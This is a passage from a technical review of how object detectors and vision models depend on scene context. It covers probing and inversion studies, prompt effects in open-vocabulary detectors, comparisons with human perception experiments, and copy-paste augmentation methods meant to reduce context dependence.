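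Singal points out that some decline is expected, since neighbouring patches have similar features anyway. But even at equal distances, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Comparing the similarity of the features directly gave a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The features seem to record an object's class more reliably than its individual identity.

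These networks therefore separate objects only partly. The probes also do not settle the main question about context, because features that mark several patches as parts of one toaster may still contain information about the microwave beside it. Neither study tested for this or examined a trained detector.

### Running a detector backwards

Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, generated images to look for associations that a detector had learned. They chose one anchor, which is a preset box position, and one class, such as "carrot". They then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of the whole image to raise the detector's score for that class at that position. They did not constrain the detector's output anywhere else.

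Images generated for one class also contained other objects, such as broccoli near a carrot, beds and couches below cats and dogs, and a potted plant next to a couch. To count these objects, Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images for each class, ran the detector on them, and kept other detections with a confidence above 0.5. More than 20% of the generated beds had a person nearby, but beds rarely appeared near generated people. Surfboards and boats tended to appear below people, and birds and umbrellas above them.

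This is good evidence that a detector's score for one object can rise when its usual companions are present, since the procedure changes pixels only to raise that score (apart from some smoothing). It doesn't show how large the rise is, because the procedure keeps searching for small gains long after a real carrot would have had a high score, and Cao and Johnson didn't measure how far the score falls if the broccoli is erased. Surfboards appeared near most of the generated people, though most photographs of people contain no surfboard, so the companions aren't simply the most common ones. A surfboard is still strong evidence for a person because surfboards seldom appear without one.

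The images for small objects had more context, such as a road under a car, while those for large objects consisted of disconnected parts and textures. In real photographs, replacing an object's texture lowered the detector's confidence more for large objects than for small ones. Both results suggest that detectors recognise a large object mainly from details of the object itself.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, trained separate networks on COCO to invert each stage of DETR, then used them to reconstruct photographs from its internal features. Reconstructions from the decoder kept the detected objects but often lost the rest, such as a row of bollards or a picture frame on a wall. The objects also became more typical. A stop sign that the researchers had recoloured green came out red, and the reconstruction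 of a man with a tie added a suit.

The missing bollards suggest that by this stage DETR represents an image more as a list of objects than as a picture of a scene. The suit is weaker evidence about context, because the reconstructing networks were also trained on COCO and fill gaps with whatever is likely. In another example, Rathjens and colleagues gave these networks only the box and top class name for each detected object, and a dark shape like a person appeared beside a horse. The input from DETR included no such person, so the reconstructing networks almost certainly added it, and they may have added the suit too.

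### What DETR's slots contain

Carion and colleagues designed DETR's decoder to process all the objects together. But in *TxT*, Steitz, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) found some evidence that the slot that detects a toaster, for example, contains rather little information about the kitchen around it.

Detectors supplied a language model with features for answering questions about photographs. Normally, the language model received features only for objects above a confidence threshold, with 10 to 100 objects per image. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of such questions.

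| Features given to the language model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 68.84% |
| Faster R-CNN, plus an average over the image | 68.08% |
| DETR | 66.33% |
| DETR, plus an average over the image | 67.60% |
| DETR, plus an average over the image, all 100 slots | 69.59% |

DETR detects objects better than Faster R-CNN on COCO, but using its features led to a score 2.5 points lower. Adding a summary of the whole image raised DETR's score by about 1.3 points and lowered Faster R-CNN's by 0.8. Steitz and colleagues conclude that DETR's features describe individual objects and leave out the scene, while Faster R-CNN's features already include enough information about the scene.

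The designs suggest the opposite, since only DETR lets every position use information from every other. Perhaps access to the whole image helps DETR separate each object from its surroundings, while Faster R-CNN lacks that access and keeps information about everything in the receptive field.

However, the comparison is confounded because Faster R-CNN used a deeper backbone and supplied 2,048 numbers per object, while DETR supplied 256. The number of features isn't the whole explanation, because adding a 256-number summary helped DETR slightly more than adding a 2,048-number one. In the last row, passing on all 100 slots, including those with low confidence, raised accuracy by another 2 points, more than the summary did. This is a bigger complication because some information about the scene may be in slots that report no object, though these slots could also contain real objects that DETR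 scored too low.

Later experiments showed that each slot holds more than a class name and a box. Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026), in *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, trained probes to predict each object's distance from the camera, which DETR was not trained to predict. For cars in computer-generated street scenes, the average error was 0.54 metres for a probe given the slot's features and 1.02 metres for one given only the box. Indoors, the errors were 0.51 and 0.77 metres.

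Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra information includes context and knowledge of typical sizes for each class. Every object in the street result was a car, so class can't explain that result, but the type of car might, since a van and a small hatchback at the same distance have boxes of different sizes. Distance is also measured from the camera to the object, so a slot could encode it without information about other objects.

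Where a detector stores such information varies even within the DETR family. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) disabled parts of trained DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO models to see which parts mattered. The learned content of the slots mattered in DETR and Deformable DETR, but it was unnecessary in DINO, a later model (unrelated to the DINOv2 and DINOv3 backbones), where the encoder performed its function instead. A finding about DETR's slots may therefore not hold for its successors.

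### Naming the other objects in the prompt

Open-vocabulary detectors can also receive context as words, because in Grounding DINO and similar designs the prompt affects the image features. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a large Grounding DINO on 5,000 COCO photographs and scored it on eight classes. Its AP50 (average precision at an IoU cutoff of 0.5) was 72.0 when the prompt listed all 80 COCO classes and 55.8 when it listed only those eight.

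To find the cause, they added names to the short prompt but still allowed the detector to report only the eight queried classes. Adding the names of other objects in the photograph recovered 12.43 points, while adding the same number of names of absent objects recovered 0.65. A second detector, LLMDet, gained 11.04 points with the names of present objects and 1.19 with the names of absent ones. The improvement therefore comes mostly from naming objects that are in the photograph, rather than from lengthening the prompt.

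The details suggest a more local effect than scene context, in which the word "vase" would make a bowl more likely. In one photograph, the short prompt asked for bowls but not vases, and the detector reported a vase as a bowl with a confidence of 0.29. Adding other names for things in the scene removed the false report. When Zhang and colleagues removed an object's own name at the stage where candidate boxes draw on the prompt, the chance that the detector would assign the object to another class rose by 15.84 points more than when they removed an absent name. The word "vase" helps the detector recognise the vase as something other than a bowl, which could account for much of the 12.43 points without any link between vases and bowls.

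The effect of a name depends on its content as well as on how much attention it gets. Suppose that added names take a share m of one attention step. To a first approximation, the score of a class changes by

Δs ≈ m (g·v − g·u)

where u is the step's output before the names were added, v is what the names contribute, and g is the direction in which the output would have to move to raise that score. If m is 0.2, the old output contributes 1.0 to the bowl score and "vase" contributes −0.5, the score falls by 0.3. If "vase" contributed 1.5, the score would rise by 0.1 for the same amount of attention. When Zhang and colleagues removed names from the prompt of Grounding DINO, this kind of calculation ranked the resulting score changes almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.94).

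The same calculation explains why a correct name can do harm: words closely related to "train" can lower the score of a real train. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an image model to suggest up to eight names for each photograph, then dropped any that were too close to the queried classes. This method recovered 12.8 of the lost points without annotations. But when the prompt already contained all 80 names, the method lowered Grounding DINO's result by 2.3 points.

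Detectors that compute image features without using the prompt changed little when names were missing from it. In Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that writes its boxes as text, a full list of names lowered the F1 score from 37.5 to 28.3, even though the model could use only the eight queried names in its answer. The list slightly improved the image features but did more harm when the model wrote its answer. Naming other objects therefore benefits only detectors that combine text and image early.

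### Weighing the three hypotheses

Faster R-CNN and YOLO do not represent objects entirely separately, since they name hidden objects too often to be using only the objects' pixels. Treating objects as separate is still a good approximation for some classes, such as dogs and giraffes, which the detectors can recognize with little context. DETR may represent objects more separately than its design suggests, but the evidence comes from question-answering scores, which also depended on feature size and the choice of slots.

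Most of the evidence for the whole-scene hypothesis shows only that one object predicts another, as when broccoli raises the score for a carrot or a sandal predicts a shirt. A detector can learn many such pairs without representing how the objects in a kitchen are arranged. The regular positions in Cao and Johnson's images, with surfboards below people and umbrellas above, come closest to showing a learned arrangement. Yet Gairola and colleagues found no measurable effect when they broke the usual arrangement of two objects, although they tested a classifier rather than a detector. Local influence also explains the peak at 100 pixels of context better than interpretation of the whole photograph does.

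Mixed features explain more of the results, including the harm done by random garments and the cat that was labeled a dog when noise surrounded it. But mixing alone doesn't predict the direction of an error, so it can't explain why networks were wrong almost every time when surroundings were swapped, or why the objects that appear around a generated carrot are vegetables. The best explanation combines mixing with training. Features from nearby pixels enter an object's representation because of how the network is built, and training strengthens the ones that help predict the class, while the others remain as interference.

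If this is right, surroundings should affect the detection of an object in two ways. Any nearby change should disturb it a little, and a change to something that usually appears with the object should also shift the object's score in a predictable direction. Both effects should fade with distance in convolutional detectors, but they need not in DETR. A probe could test DETR by predicting from the toaster's slot whether the photograph contains a microwave. It would have to do better than a guess based on how often the two appear together, and the test photographs would need to include microwaves both near the toaster and far from it. COCO's annotations already record which photographs contain microwaves, so Kim and colleagues' method would need little change.

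## When context helps, and how human viewers compare

Microwaves and toasters often appear together, so a detector is usually right to treat one as evidence for the other. When an object is small or blurred, its surroundings may even be the best evidence of what it is. Relying on context is a fault only if the detector gives the surroundings too much weight or learned from scenes unlike the ones it now has to interpret. People rely on context too, and they can be compared with detectors through experiments that show them strange scenes for a fraction of a second.

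### A keyboard or a tray

Suppose a blurred grey rectangle near a monitor looks equally like a keyboard and a tray. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two:

P(keyboard | shape, monitor) / P(tray | shape, monitor) = [P(shape | keyboard) / P(shape | tray)] × [P(keyboard | monitor) / P(tray | monitor)]

The first factor on the right compares how likely the shape is for each class, and here it is 1. The second is the prior odds, the number of keyboards per tray near monitors. This form of the rule assumes that a keyboard looks the same with or without a monitor nearby. If the prior odds are 9 to 1, the rectangle has a 90% probability of being a keyboard. A detector that ignored the monitor would have to guess, and if trays and keyboards were equally common overall, it would be wrong half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

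Now suppose someone installs the detector in a canteen, where screens show the menu and trays outnumber keyboards four to one. Bayes' rule still holds there, but the detector uses the prior from offices, with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a keyboard. It therefore labels every blurred rectangle near a screen a keyboard and is wrong 80% of the time, more often than if it guessed at random.

A clear view protects against a bad prior. Suppose the context favors a keyboard over a tray by 9 to 1. If a visible rim is 100 times more likely on a tray than on a keyboard, the odds become 9 to 100, and the probability of a keyboard falls to about 8%. A good detector should therefore rely less on context as the object gets clearer. By this standard, mistaking a blurred tray for a keyboard is understandable, but missing a large, sharp elephant in a living room is a fault, since hardly anything else looks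 like an elephant.

The severity of each kind of error also matters. If hitting an obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing, a car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle exceeds about 1%. A detector can then correctly treat cows on motorways as rare without endangering anyone, as long as it still scores a real cow above that level. In ContextShift, detectors sometimes returned no suitable box for objects on incompatible backgrounds, even at very low confidence, which is worrying because a lower threshold would not recover those objects.

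### How much other objects can add

Researchers have often added explicit rules about context to detectors, with modest results. *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (Barnea and Ben-Shahar, 2017) compared 12 such papers. On PASCAL, an older detection dataset, most methods gained less than 2 AP points for most classes, and some lost accuracy. Barnea and Ben-Shahar calculated how much an ideal method could gain, to find out whether the methods or the contextual information limited the gains.

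They sorted Faster R-CNN's detections of each COCO class into ten bands by confidence. Then they split each band in two by a yes-or-no relation, such as whether the photograph also contains a mouse, and ranked the 20 groups by their ratio of true to false detections. They took the relations from human annotations, so the context was always correct.

For example, suppose 100 keyboard detections have the same confidence and 50 are right. Sixty of the detections are in photographs with a monitor, and 45 of those are right. Of the other 40, only 5 are right. If the ranking ignores the monitor, precision is 0.5 throughout, so AP is 0.5. Ranking the 60 first gives a precision of 0.75 for the first 90% of the keyboards and 0.5 for the rest, which raises AP to 0.725.

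For each class, the team searched many relations and pairs of relations and kept whichever gave the largest gain. The table shows two of the classes that gained most and two that gained least.

| Class | Largest gain (AP points) | Most helpful relation |
|---|---|---|
| Suitcase | 5.5 | another suitcase in the photograph |
| Hot dog | 4.7 | a person and another hot dog in the photograph |
| Cat | 1.6 | a bowl or another cat in the photograph |
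| Zebra | 1.5 | another zebra to the left or right |

Most classes could gain more than 2 points, but on the KITTI street scenes, with a different detector, cars gained at most 0.7 points, pedestrians 1.8 and cyclists 1.6.

These figures measure only part of the value of context. Faster R-CNN's features already include some of an object's surroundings, so the calculation covers only what an explicit rule could add. Reranking also can't recover an object for which the detector returned no box. In other ways the figures are too high, because no real system reads the context perfectly, and the team chose the best relation after seeing the results. As a check, they tried random yes-or-no labels, which gave much smaller gains. But this check underestimates the role of luck, because it averages ten random trials, while the real gains come from the best of many relations.

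When the team required an IoU of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the gains for most COCO classes fell to nearly the level of the random labels. Knowing that there is a monitor nearby can't help a program choose between a box that fits a keyboard and one that covers only its left half, because both boxes are beside the same monitor.

Barnea and Ben-Shahar tested this explanation by measuring how well the best relation separated confident true detections from an equal number of confident false ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. For pedestrians in KITTI, the best relation classified 67% of detections correctly when the false ones were objects of another class, 61% when they were background, and 55% when they were badly placed boxes. Separation was similarly weak for badly placed boxes in COCO. A rule that raises scores in favourable surroundings will also raise the scores of these boxes,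 which may be why some methods made detection worse. The gains might differ for a current detector, but the difficulty with badly placed boxes should remain.

### Tiny pictures

If the Bayesian account is right, context should help most when the object is hard to see. In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen tested this with 11 people and 265 photographs, shown both at full size and shrunk to 32 pixels on the longer side. The participants assigned each outlined region to one of 21 classes. A program did the same task by combining each region's appearance with what it had learned about which classes occur together, where and at what size.

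| Viewer and picture | Accuracy with the object alone | Accuracy with the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| People, full size | 96% | 98% |
| People, 32 pixels | 66% | 89% |
| Program, full size | 86% | 89% |
| Program, 32 pixels | 65% | 78% |

Context raised people's accuracy by 2 points when the picture was clear and by 23 when it was tiny. When the object was blanked out of the tiny pictures, people still named it correctly 67% of the time, although its visible outline gave away its shape. They also took longer when they saw only the tiny object or only its surroundings (a median of about 4.75 seconds) than when they saw the whole tiny picture (2.75 seconds).

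People and the program did about equally well on tiny objects shown alone, but people improved much more when they could also see the surroundings. This is unsurprising, since the program was trained on fewer than 300 photographs.

Current models also benefit from context in ordinary images. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that replacing natural surroundings with black, white or noise lowered recognition accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Recognition fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, without the peak at intermediate compatibility that ContextShift found in detectors.

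### What people miss at a glance

Psychologists have known for decades that people have trouble with objects out of context. In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed 96 students line drawings of scenes for 150 milliseconds each, too briefly for a second look. The students first read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". After the drawing disappeared, a dot marked a position, and they said whether the named object had been there. In many drawings, an object broke one to three of the five relations that Biederman had proposed, for example by floating or by being in the wrong kind of scene.

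The students missed 24.9% of objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke a relation. To check that they weren't just more reluctant to say yes, the team calculated d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The students' d′ fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three relations. When the students detected an odd object, they took 31 milliseconds longer on average.

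How well people detected an object also depended on what was odd about it. After correcting for visibility, the team found a d′ of 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely scene, 1.05 for a wrong position and 0.61 for a wrong size. Detectors behaved differently in ContextShift, where enlarging an object reduced misses and moving it did little harm, but an incompatible background did much more harm.

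*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) tested how much context helps people name objects in COCO photographs. Participants saw a box marking where the object would be, then saw the picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word for the object. With only a crop around the object, they correctly named 14% of the smallest objects, and the full photograph raised this almost fivefold. For the largest objects, the full photograph raised accuracy by only about a tenth.

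The team also pasted objects into photographs of other objects, either of the same class (a suitable background) or of a different class (an unsuitable one). *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) later tested Faster R-CNN on the same pictures. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly. Object size is the approximate angle the object covered in the viewer's field of view.

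| Object size | People, crop only | People, suitable / unsuitable background | Faster R-CNN, crop only | Faster R-CNN, suitable / unsuitable background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 10.1 | 18.8 / 5.9 | 7.2 | 10.9 / 5.9 |
| 2° | 38.9 | 48.6 / 22.3 | 16.5 | 27.3 / 20.1 |
| 4° | 62.0 | 66.0 / 38.8 | 42.9 | 53.2 / 39.0 |
| 8° | 77.4 | 70.7 / 59.0 | 64.6 | 64.3 / 55.0 |

Unsuitable backgrounds reduced people's accuracy more than Faster R-CNN's at every object size, both in percentage points and as a share of their accuracy. People also did worse with an unsuitable background than with almost no background. Even on suitable new backgrounds, they named only 70.7% of the largest objects, compared with 88.7% in the original photographs, possibly because pasting introduced cut edges or wrong relative sizes.

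The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. Faster R-CNN received the exact box and chose from 55 classes, while people saw the picture only briefly and could type any word. But Faster R-CNN was trained only on photographs, while people have a lifetime of experience with real objects. Bomatter and colleagues therefore give more weight to how accuracy changes between conditions, for people and for the model, than to the absolute scores.

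Cutting the time people saw the image from 200 milliseconds to 50 made little difference to their accuracy. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, seeing the surroundings for just 25 milliseconds before the object appeared helped. Context also helped when it was moderately blurred, or when the team cut the picture into four pieces and rearranged them around the piece with the object. The benefit shrank with 16 or 64 pieces. People thus seem to get much of their contextual information quickly and from near the object. Similarly, YOLO and Faster R-CNN did best with about 100 pixels of surroundings.

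### Floating mugs in a virtual home

Pasting an object into an image changes several kinds of context at once. Bomatter and colleagues separated them by generating 15,773 images in a simulated home. There they could lift a mug 25 centimetres into the air or put a microwave in the bathroom without leaving cut edges. They again showed people each image for 200 milliseconds.

People were less accurate when an object was lifted into the air. Small floating objects were slightly harder to name than the same objects on a plain background, and floating objects in unlikely places were harder still. Making an object two to four times larger also lowered accuracy, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

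The team compared people with several models across 12 combinations of context and object size. Faster R-CNN's accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with people's, while the team's own model, CRTNet, reached 0.89. CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone (y_t) and another from the object with its surroundings (y_t,c), then combines them:

y = p · y_t + (1 − p) · y_t,c

where p is the model's confidence in the first prediction. This resembles the Bayesian rule in that a clear object reduces the influence of its surroundings.

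The correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do, because a version that used only the object also scored 0.89. Both people and models find small objects hard, which could explain much of the agreement. Weighting by confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate, and it did not prevent errors. On the pasted photographs, CRTNet lost between 21 and 40 points when the background was unsuitable, more than people did at every object size.

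### Giant toothbrushes

People can miss an odd object even when they have time to look around. In *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (2017), Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues gave 60 students one second to search computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush. In some scenes the object was three to four times its normal size.

The students missed the giant objects more often. Among objects that other people could easily name on a grey background, they missed 16% at normal size and 29% at giant size. Eye tracking showed that the difference remained even when students looked directly at the object, as they still missed 12% of normal objects and 24% of giant ones. When the team enlarged the whole scene along with the object, students found it almost every time, so the problem was its size relative to everything else.

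Faster R-CNN, YOLO and a third detector showed no such loss, as their average confidence did not fall when the object was enlarged. This comparison is less convincing because the detectors had learned only three of the target classes, and people and detectors saw only 12 images in common, although the team added 31 more scenes for the detectors. A giant object also gives a detector more pixels, which could offset any harm from its unusual size. Testing the detectors on the fully enlarged scenes would have shown whether this happened.

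Eckstein and colleagues argue that missing giant objects is a side effect of a useful strategy. Someone looking for a phone can ignore anything far too large to be one. Faster R-CNN assigned a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near a person's hand was a cell phone, though the keyboard was five times as large as the hand. People rarely made such mistakes in a test with ten photographs. Because the team chose these photographs to illustrate the point, the results don't show how often detectors make this error, but the keyboard example shows how ignoring relative size can cause false positives.

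### Different errors and different limits

With enough time, people usually recognise objects that are out of context, as they did in the generated scenes that Gairola and colleagues showed them. The other experiments, in which people missed objects, had a time limit. People can often correct a mistake by looking again, but extra time doesn't change an ordinary detector's output.

The errors may also spread differently in people and detectors. In the experiment by Biederman and colleagues, students had more trouble detecting a sofa when it floated in a street, but the floating sofa had no measurable effect on how well they detected a normally placed fire hydrant. In the transplanting study, a pasted object sometimes changed a detector's output for other objects that it didn't touch. These changes were rare, though, and an equally rare effect in people might be hard to see in the students'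 miss rates. A fair test would show people and detectors the same pictures and measure how well each detects the other objects.

Recent comparisons suggest that people also use context, and can benefit from it more than some networks do. Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?*, placed objects in simulated rooms and in scrambled versions of those rooms. People recognised objects better in the intact rooms, especially when the objects were partly hidden, crowded or seen from an unusual angle. Convolutional networks and vision transformers didn't show this advantage, while models trained with language, such as CLIP, came close to human accuracy. The vision-only networks may still have used the surroundings, but responded similarly to intact and scrambled rooms.

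Scene context can help or hinder vision-language models, which describe images in words, as it does people. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that the scene helped these models identify objects that belonged there but distracted them from objects that didn't, such as an unrelated object in place of an office laptop. Human use of context also varies with the task. In *Why scrambling sometimes fails*, Nuthmann and Faul (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which scrambling a scene didn't slow people's search, and link the size of scrambling's effect to how the experimenter specifies the target.

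People can also learn a new prior quickly when the usual one stops fitting, whereas a standard detector would keep the old one until someone retrained it. By the last seven scenes of the giant-object experiment, the students' extra misses had become less frequent. In *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022), participants learned invented rules about which objects go with which surroundings, without labels or feedback, and then used them to infer what a hidden object was.

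## Training detectors to depend less on context

Retraining a detector can change its prior and also test why the original detector failed. Suppose a detector misses toasters beside cars because its training photographs almost never show the two together. Adding images that do should reduce the misses. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something else, such as the network's design or the size of the toasters. Most of these experiments use data augmentation, which creates extra training images by altering existing ones.

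A detector that no longer uses a counter as evidence for a toaster may perform worse on photographs of ordinary kitchens. These experiments therefore need to report both AP on unedited photographs and a measure of context dependence, such as the typicality gap. Many augmentation studies report only AP.

### Random places or plausible ones

Researchers disagree about whether objects pasted into training images need a plausible setting. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) trained a separate single-stage detector, BlitzNet, for each of 20 classes on 1,464 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. During training, they pasted up to two objects of the class into half of the photographs that lacked it. They put the objects in random places for some detectors and in places chosen by a second network for others.

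This second network receives the surroundings of a box, with the contents blanked out, and predicts which class, if any, the box contained. For each photograph, the program tries 200 random boxes, keeps those with a score above 0.8 for some class, and pastes in an object of about the right shape.

Random placement lowered average AP from 58.0 to 56.9, while guided placement raised it to 62.0. The effect of random placement varied widely by class. AP for tables fell by 15.7 points, which accounts for about two thirds of the net loss over the 20 classes, while AP for birds rose by 6.3. Dvornik and colleagues point out that birds appear in many settings anyway.

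To separate the effect of context from that of cut edges, they ran two more tests on five classes. When they replaced every real training example with a cut-out on a random background, average AP fell to 33.9. When they instead enlarged each object slightly and pasted it back over itself, which creates cut edges but keeps the setting, average AP was 51.6. They give the baseline as 48.7, but their baseline scores for the five classes average 50.7, so enlarging the objects helped by about 1 point, not 3. With either baseline, cut edges did no visible harm when objects stayed in their original setting.

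*Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation* (Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about random placement. Its method picks two COCO photographs at random, rescales and flips each one, and copies a random subset of the objects from one into the other. It then deletes the labels of objects left completely hidden and corrects the boxes of those left partly hidden. The paper estimates that 46.8% of the resulting images mix an indoor photograph with an outdoor one. AP on ordinary photographs still rose in all seven models compared, by 1.3 points on average.

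| Team | Training photographs | Detector | AP without pasting | AP with random pasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvornik | 1,464 from VOC | BlitzNet, one class at a time | 58.0 | 56.9 |
| Dvornik | 118,000 from COCO | BlitzNet | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| Dvornik | 118,000 from COCO | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| Ghiasi | 118,000 from COCO | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| Ghiasi | 118,000 from COCO | Mask R-CNN, EfficientNet-B7 | 48.5 | 50.0 |

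### Looking for the difference

The dataset can't explain the disagreement, because random placement also hurt results on COCO. Those results, in the second and third rows, come from *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), a longer version of the first paper. Guided placement raised the same two scores to 28.0 and 39.1.

Blending can't explain the difference either. Ghiasi and colleagues got the same AP, 50.0, with smoothed and unsmoothed edges. Dvornik and colleagues tried several kinds of blending, and none made random placement useful. They also pasted in unlabelled objects of other classes, as "distractors", so that a cut edge would no longer reveal a labelled object, but this didn't help.

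Longer training makes the benefit of random placement larger, but evidently isn't necessary for it. Ghiasi and colleagues trained some models for 576 epochs (passes through the training set), but they also found gains at the usual 24 and 36 epochs, and a gain of 1.0 point for Mask R-CNN at 48. Dvornik and colleagues trained their Mask R-CNN with guided placement for about 49 epochs, judging by its batch size. They don't give a separate figure for random placement, but if it was similar, the two teams got opposite results from much the same detector after much the same training.

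Ghiasi and colleagues also varied the number of pasted objects and the range of scales. Pasting a single object gained 0.6 points, pasting all the objects from the other photograph gained 1.2, and pasting a random subset gained 1.5. Pasting helped whether the range of scales was narrow or very wide.

One remaining possible explanation is the treatment of hidden objects. In the detection experiments, Dvornik and colleagues deleted an old box only if its IoU with the new one was above 0.8. If a dog of 200 by 200 pixels is pasted over a cup of 50 by 50, the cup is mostly or completely hidden, but the IoU of the two boxes is only 0.06. The cup's label therefore stays, and the detector is trained to report a cup that is barely visible, if at all. With random pasting, BlitzNet's AP fell by 1.4 points on small COCO objects and 0.3 on large ones, which is consistent with this explanation. It can't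 be the whole explanation, because the single-class detectors had no old boxes of the relevant class to hide. The pasting programs also differ in whether they can keep objects together. The program used by Ghiasi and colleagues can copy a rider and horse from the same photograph as a pair, so some pasted objects appear with the objects that usually accompany them.

Ghiasi and colleagues showed that a gain doesn't require a plausible setting, but they did not test guided placement, so a plausible setting might still help. A direct comparison would use the same program, labels and training length for both placement rules.

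Guided placement seems most useful when there is little training data, as Jamali and colleagues also conclude in their review. It added 4.0 points for detectors of a single VOC class, 1.3 for a detector of all 20 classes, and 0.5 to 0.7 on COCO. But random pasting also helped most with little data. With a tenth of COCO, it raised AP by 6.9 points over training with the narrow range of scales.

Pasting objects only into plausible settings still makes sense for some uses. *Multiclass Semantic Segmentation of Wildland Fire Images* (2026) pastes clusters of fire only where the surrounding mix of ash and vegetation suits them, on the grounds that implausible fires make the training data less valid. A model used only on aerial images of wildfires loses little by learning where they burn. But guided placement might make a household robot worse at finding a toaster in a garage, because it adds training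 images of toasters on counters. Neither team measured this, since both tested only on ordinary photographs.

### Choosing unusual companions on purpose

Random pasting breaks up familiar pairs only by accident. Gairola and colleagues designed Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS) to do it deliberately. For each training photograph, the program takes the class of the largest labelled object as the anchor, a. It then draws the class j of each object to paste with probability

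P(j | a) ∝ π(j) exp(β A(a, j)), where A(a, j) = (1 − NPMI(a, j)) / 2

Here π(j) is the same for every class, and A is the atypicality of the pair, which runs from 0 for classes that always appear together to 1 for classes that never do. The constant β sets how strongly the program favours unusual pairs. At β = 0, all classes are equally likely. Gairola and colleagues use β = 3.5.

Suppose the largest object is a toaster and the program can choose only a microwave, a car or a giraffe. The first two NPMI scores below are the invented ones from the start of the report.

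| Class | NPMI with toaster | A | exp(3.5 × A) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.51 | 0.245 | 2.4 | 5% |
| Car | −0.16 | 0.58 | 7.6 | 18% |
| Giraffe | never together | 1 | 33.1 | 77% |

The program draws a category by picking a random number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.05 gives a microwave, one between 0.05 and 0.23 gives a car, and anything higher gives a giraffe. If the number is 0.40, the program takes a giraffe from its stock of cut-outs, picks a size from the usual range for giraffes in that stock, pastes the giraffe at a random position, and corrects the labels of any objects the giraffe covers.

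The rule gives a class much more weight if it never appears with the other class in the pair than if the two appear together once. If the toaster and car of the example shared a single photograph, the pair would score −0.28 and the car's weight would be 9.4, instead of 33.1 without that photograph. One picture in 100,000 can therefore change how often the program pastes a class by a factor of 3.5.

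In the main experiments, AAS combines its sampling rule with generated scenes and weight averaging. Gairola and colleagues start with a model already trained on pasted images. They repeat its last epochs using the new rule and a small number of generated scenes containing unusual combinations of objects, then average the resulting weights with the starting model's. They tested this with two pasting methods: Simple Copy-Paste, from Ghiasi and colleagues, and X-Paste, which adds generated cut-outs to the real ones.

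| Model | Training | Score on COCO | Typicality gap, COCO | Typicality gap, STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO | standard | 51.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Co-DINO | Simple Copy-Paste | 52.1 | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Co-DINO | Simple Copy-Paste + AAS | 52.9 | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Co-DINO | X-Paste | 50.9 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| Co-DINO | X-Paste + AAS | 51.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Grounding DINO | as released | 56.9 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
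| Grounding DINO | X-Paste | 58.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Grounding DINO | X-Paste + AAS | 58.9 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| DINOv3 classifier | standard | 81.9 | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| DINOv3 classifier | Simple Copy-Paste | 81.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| DINOv3 classifier | X-Paste | 82.1 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| DINOv3 classifier | X-Paste + AAS | 82.5 | 3.9 | −0.8 |

Gairola and colleagues report that AAS reduces the gap by up to 1.6 points on COCO and 23.0 on STRANGE-Bench. Both figures compare a DINOv3 classifier trained with X-Paste and AAS to the standard DINOv3 classifier, which isn't a detector, and X-Paste alone accounts for 1.4 and 22.9 of those points. Over four training runs, the classifier's average gap on COCO was 4.2 points with X-Paste and 4.1 with AAS added. For Co-DINO, the largest reductions with AAS were 0.7 points on COCO and 5.3 on the generated scenes of STRANGE-Bench, where ordinary pasting again accounted for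 much of the reduction.

The gain that AAS adds could come from its sampling rule, generated scenes or weight averaging. Gairola and colleagues tested the rule on its own only in a simple classifier on fixed DINOv3 features, with one training run per method. The rule reduced the STRANGE-Bench gap from 8.1 to 6.0 and left the COCO gap at 5.9. Favouring unusual pairs therefore probably helps somewhat, but the choice of which objects to pair matters less than pasting objects at all.

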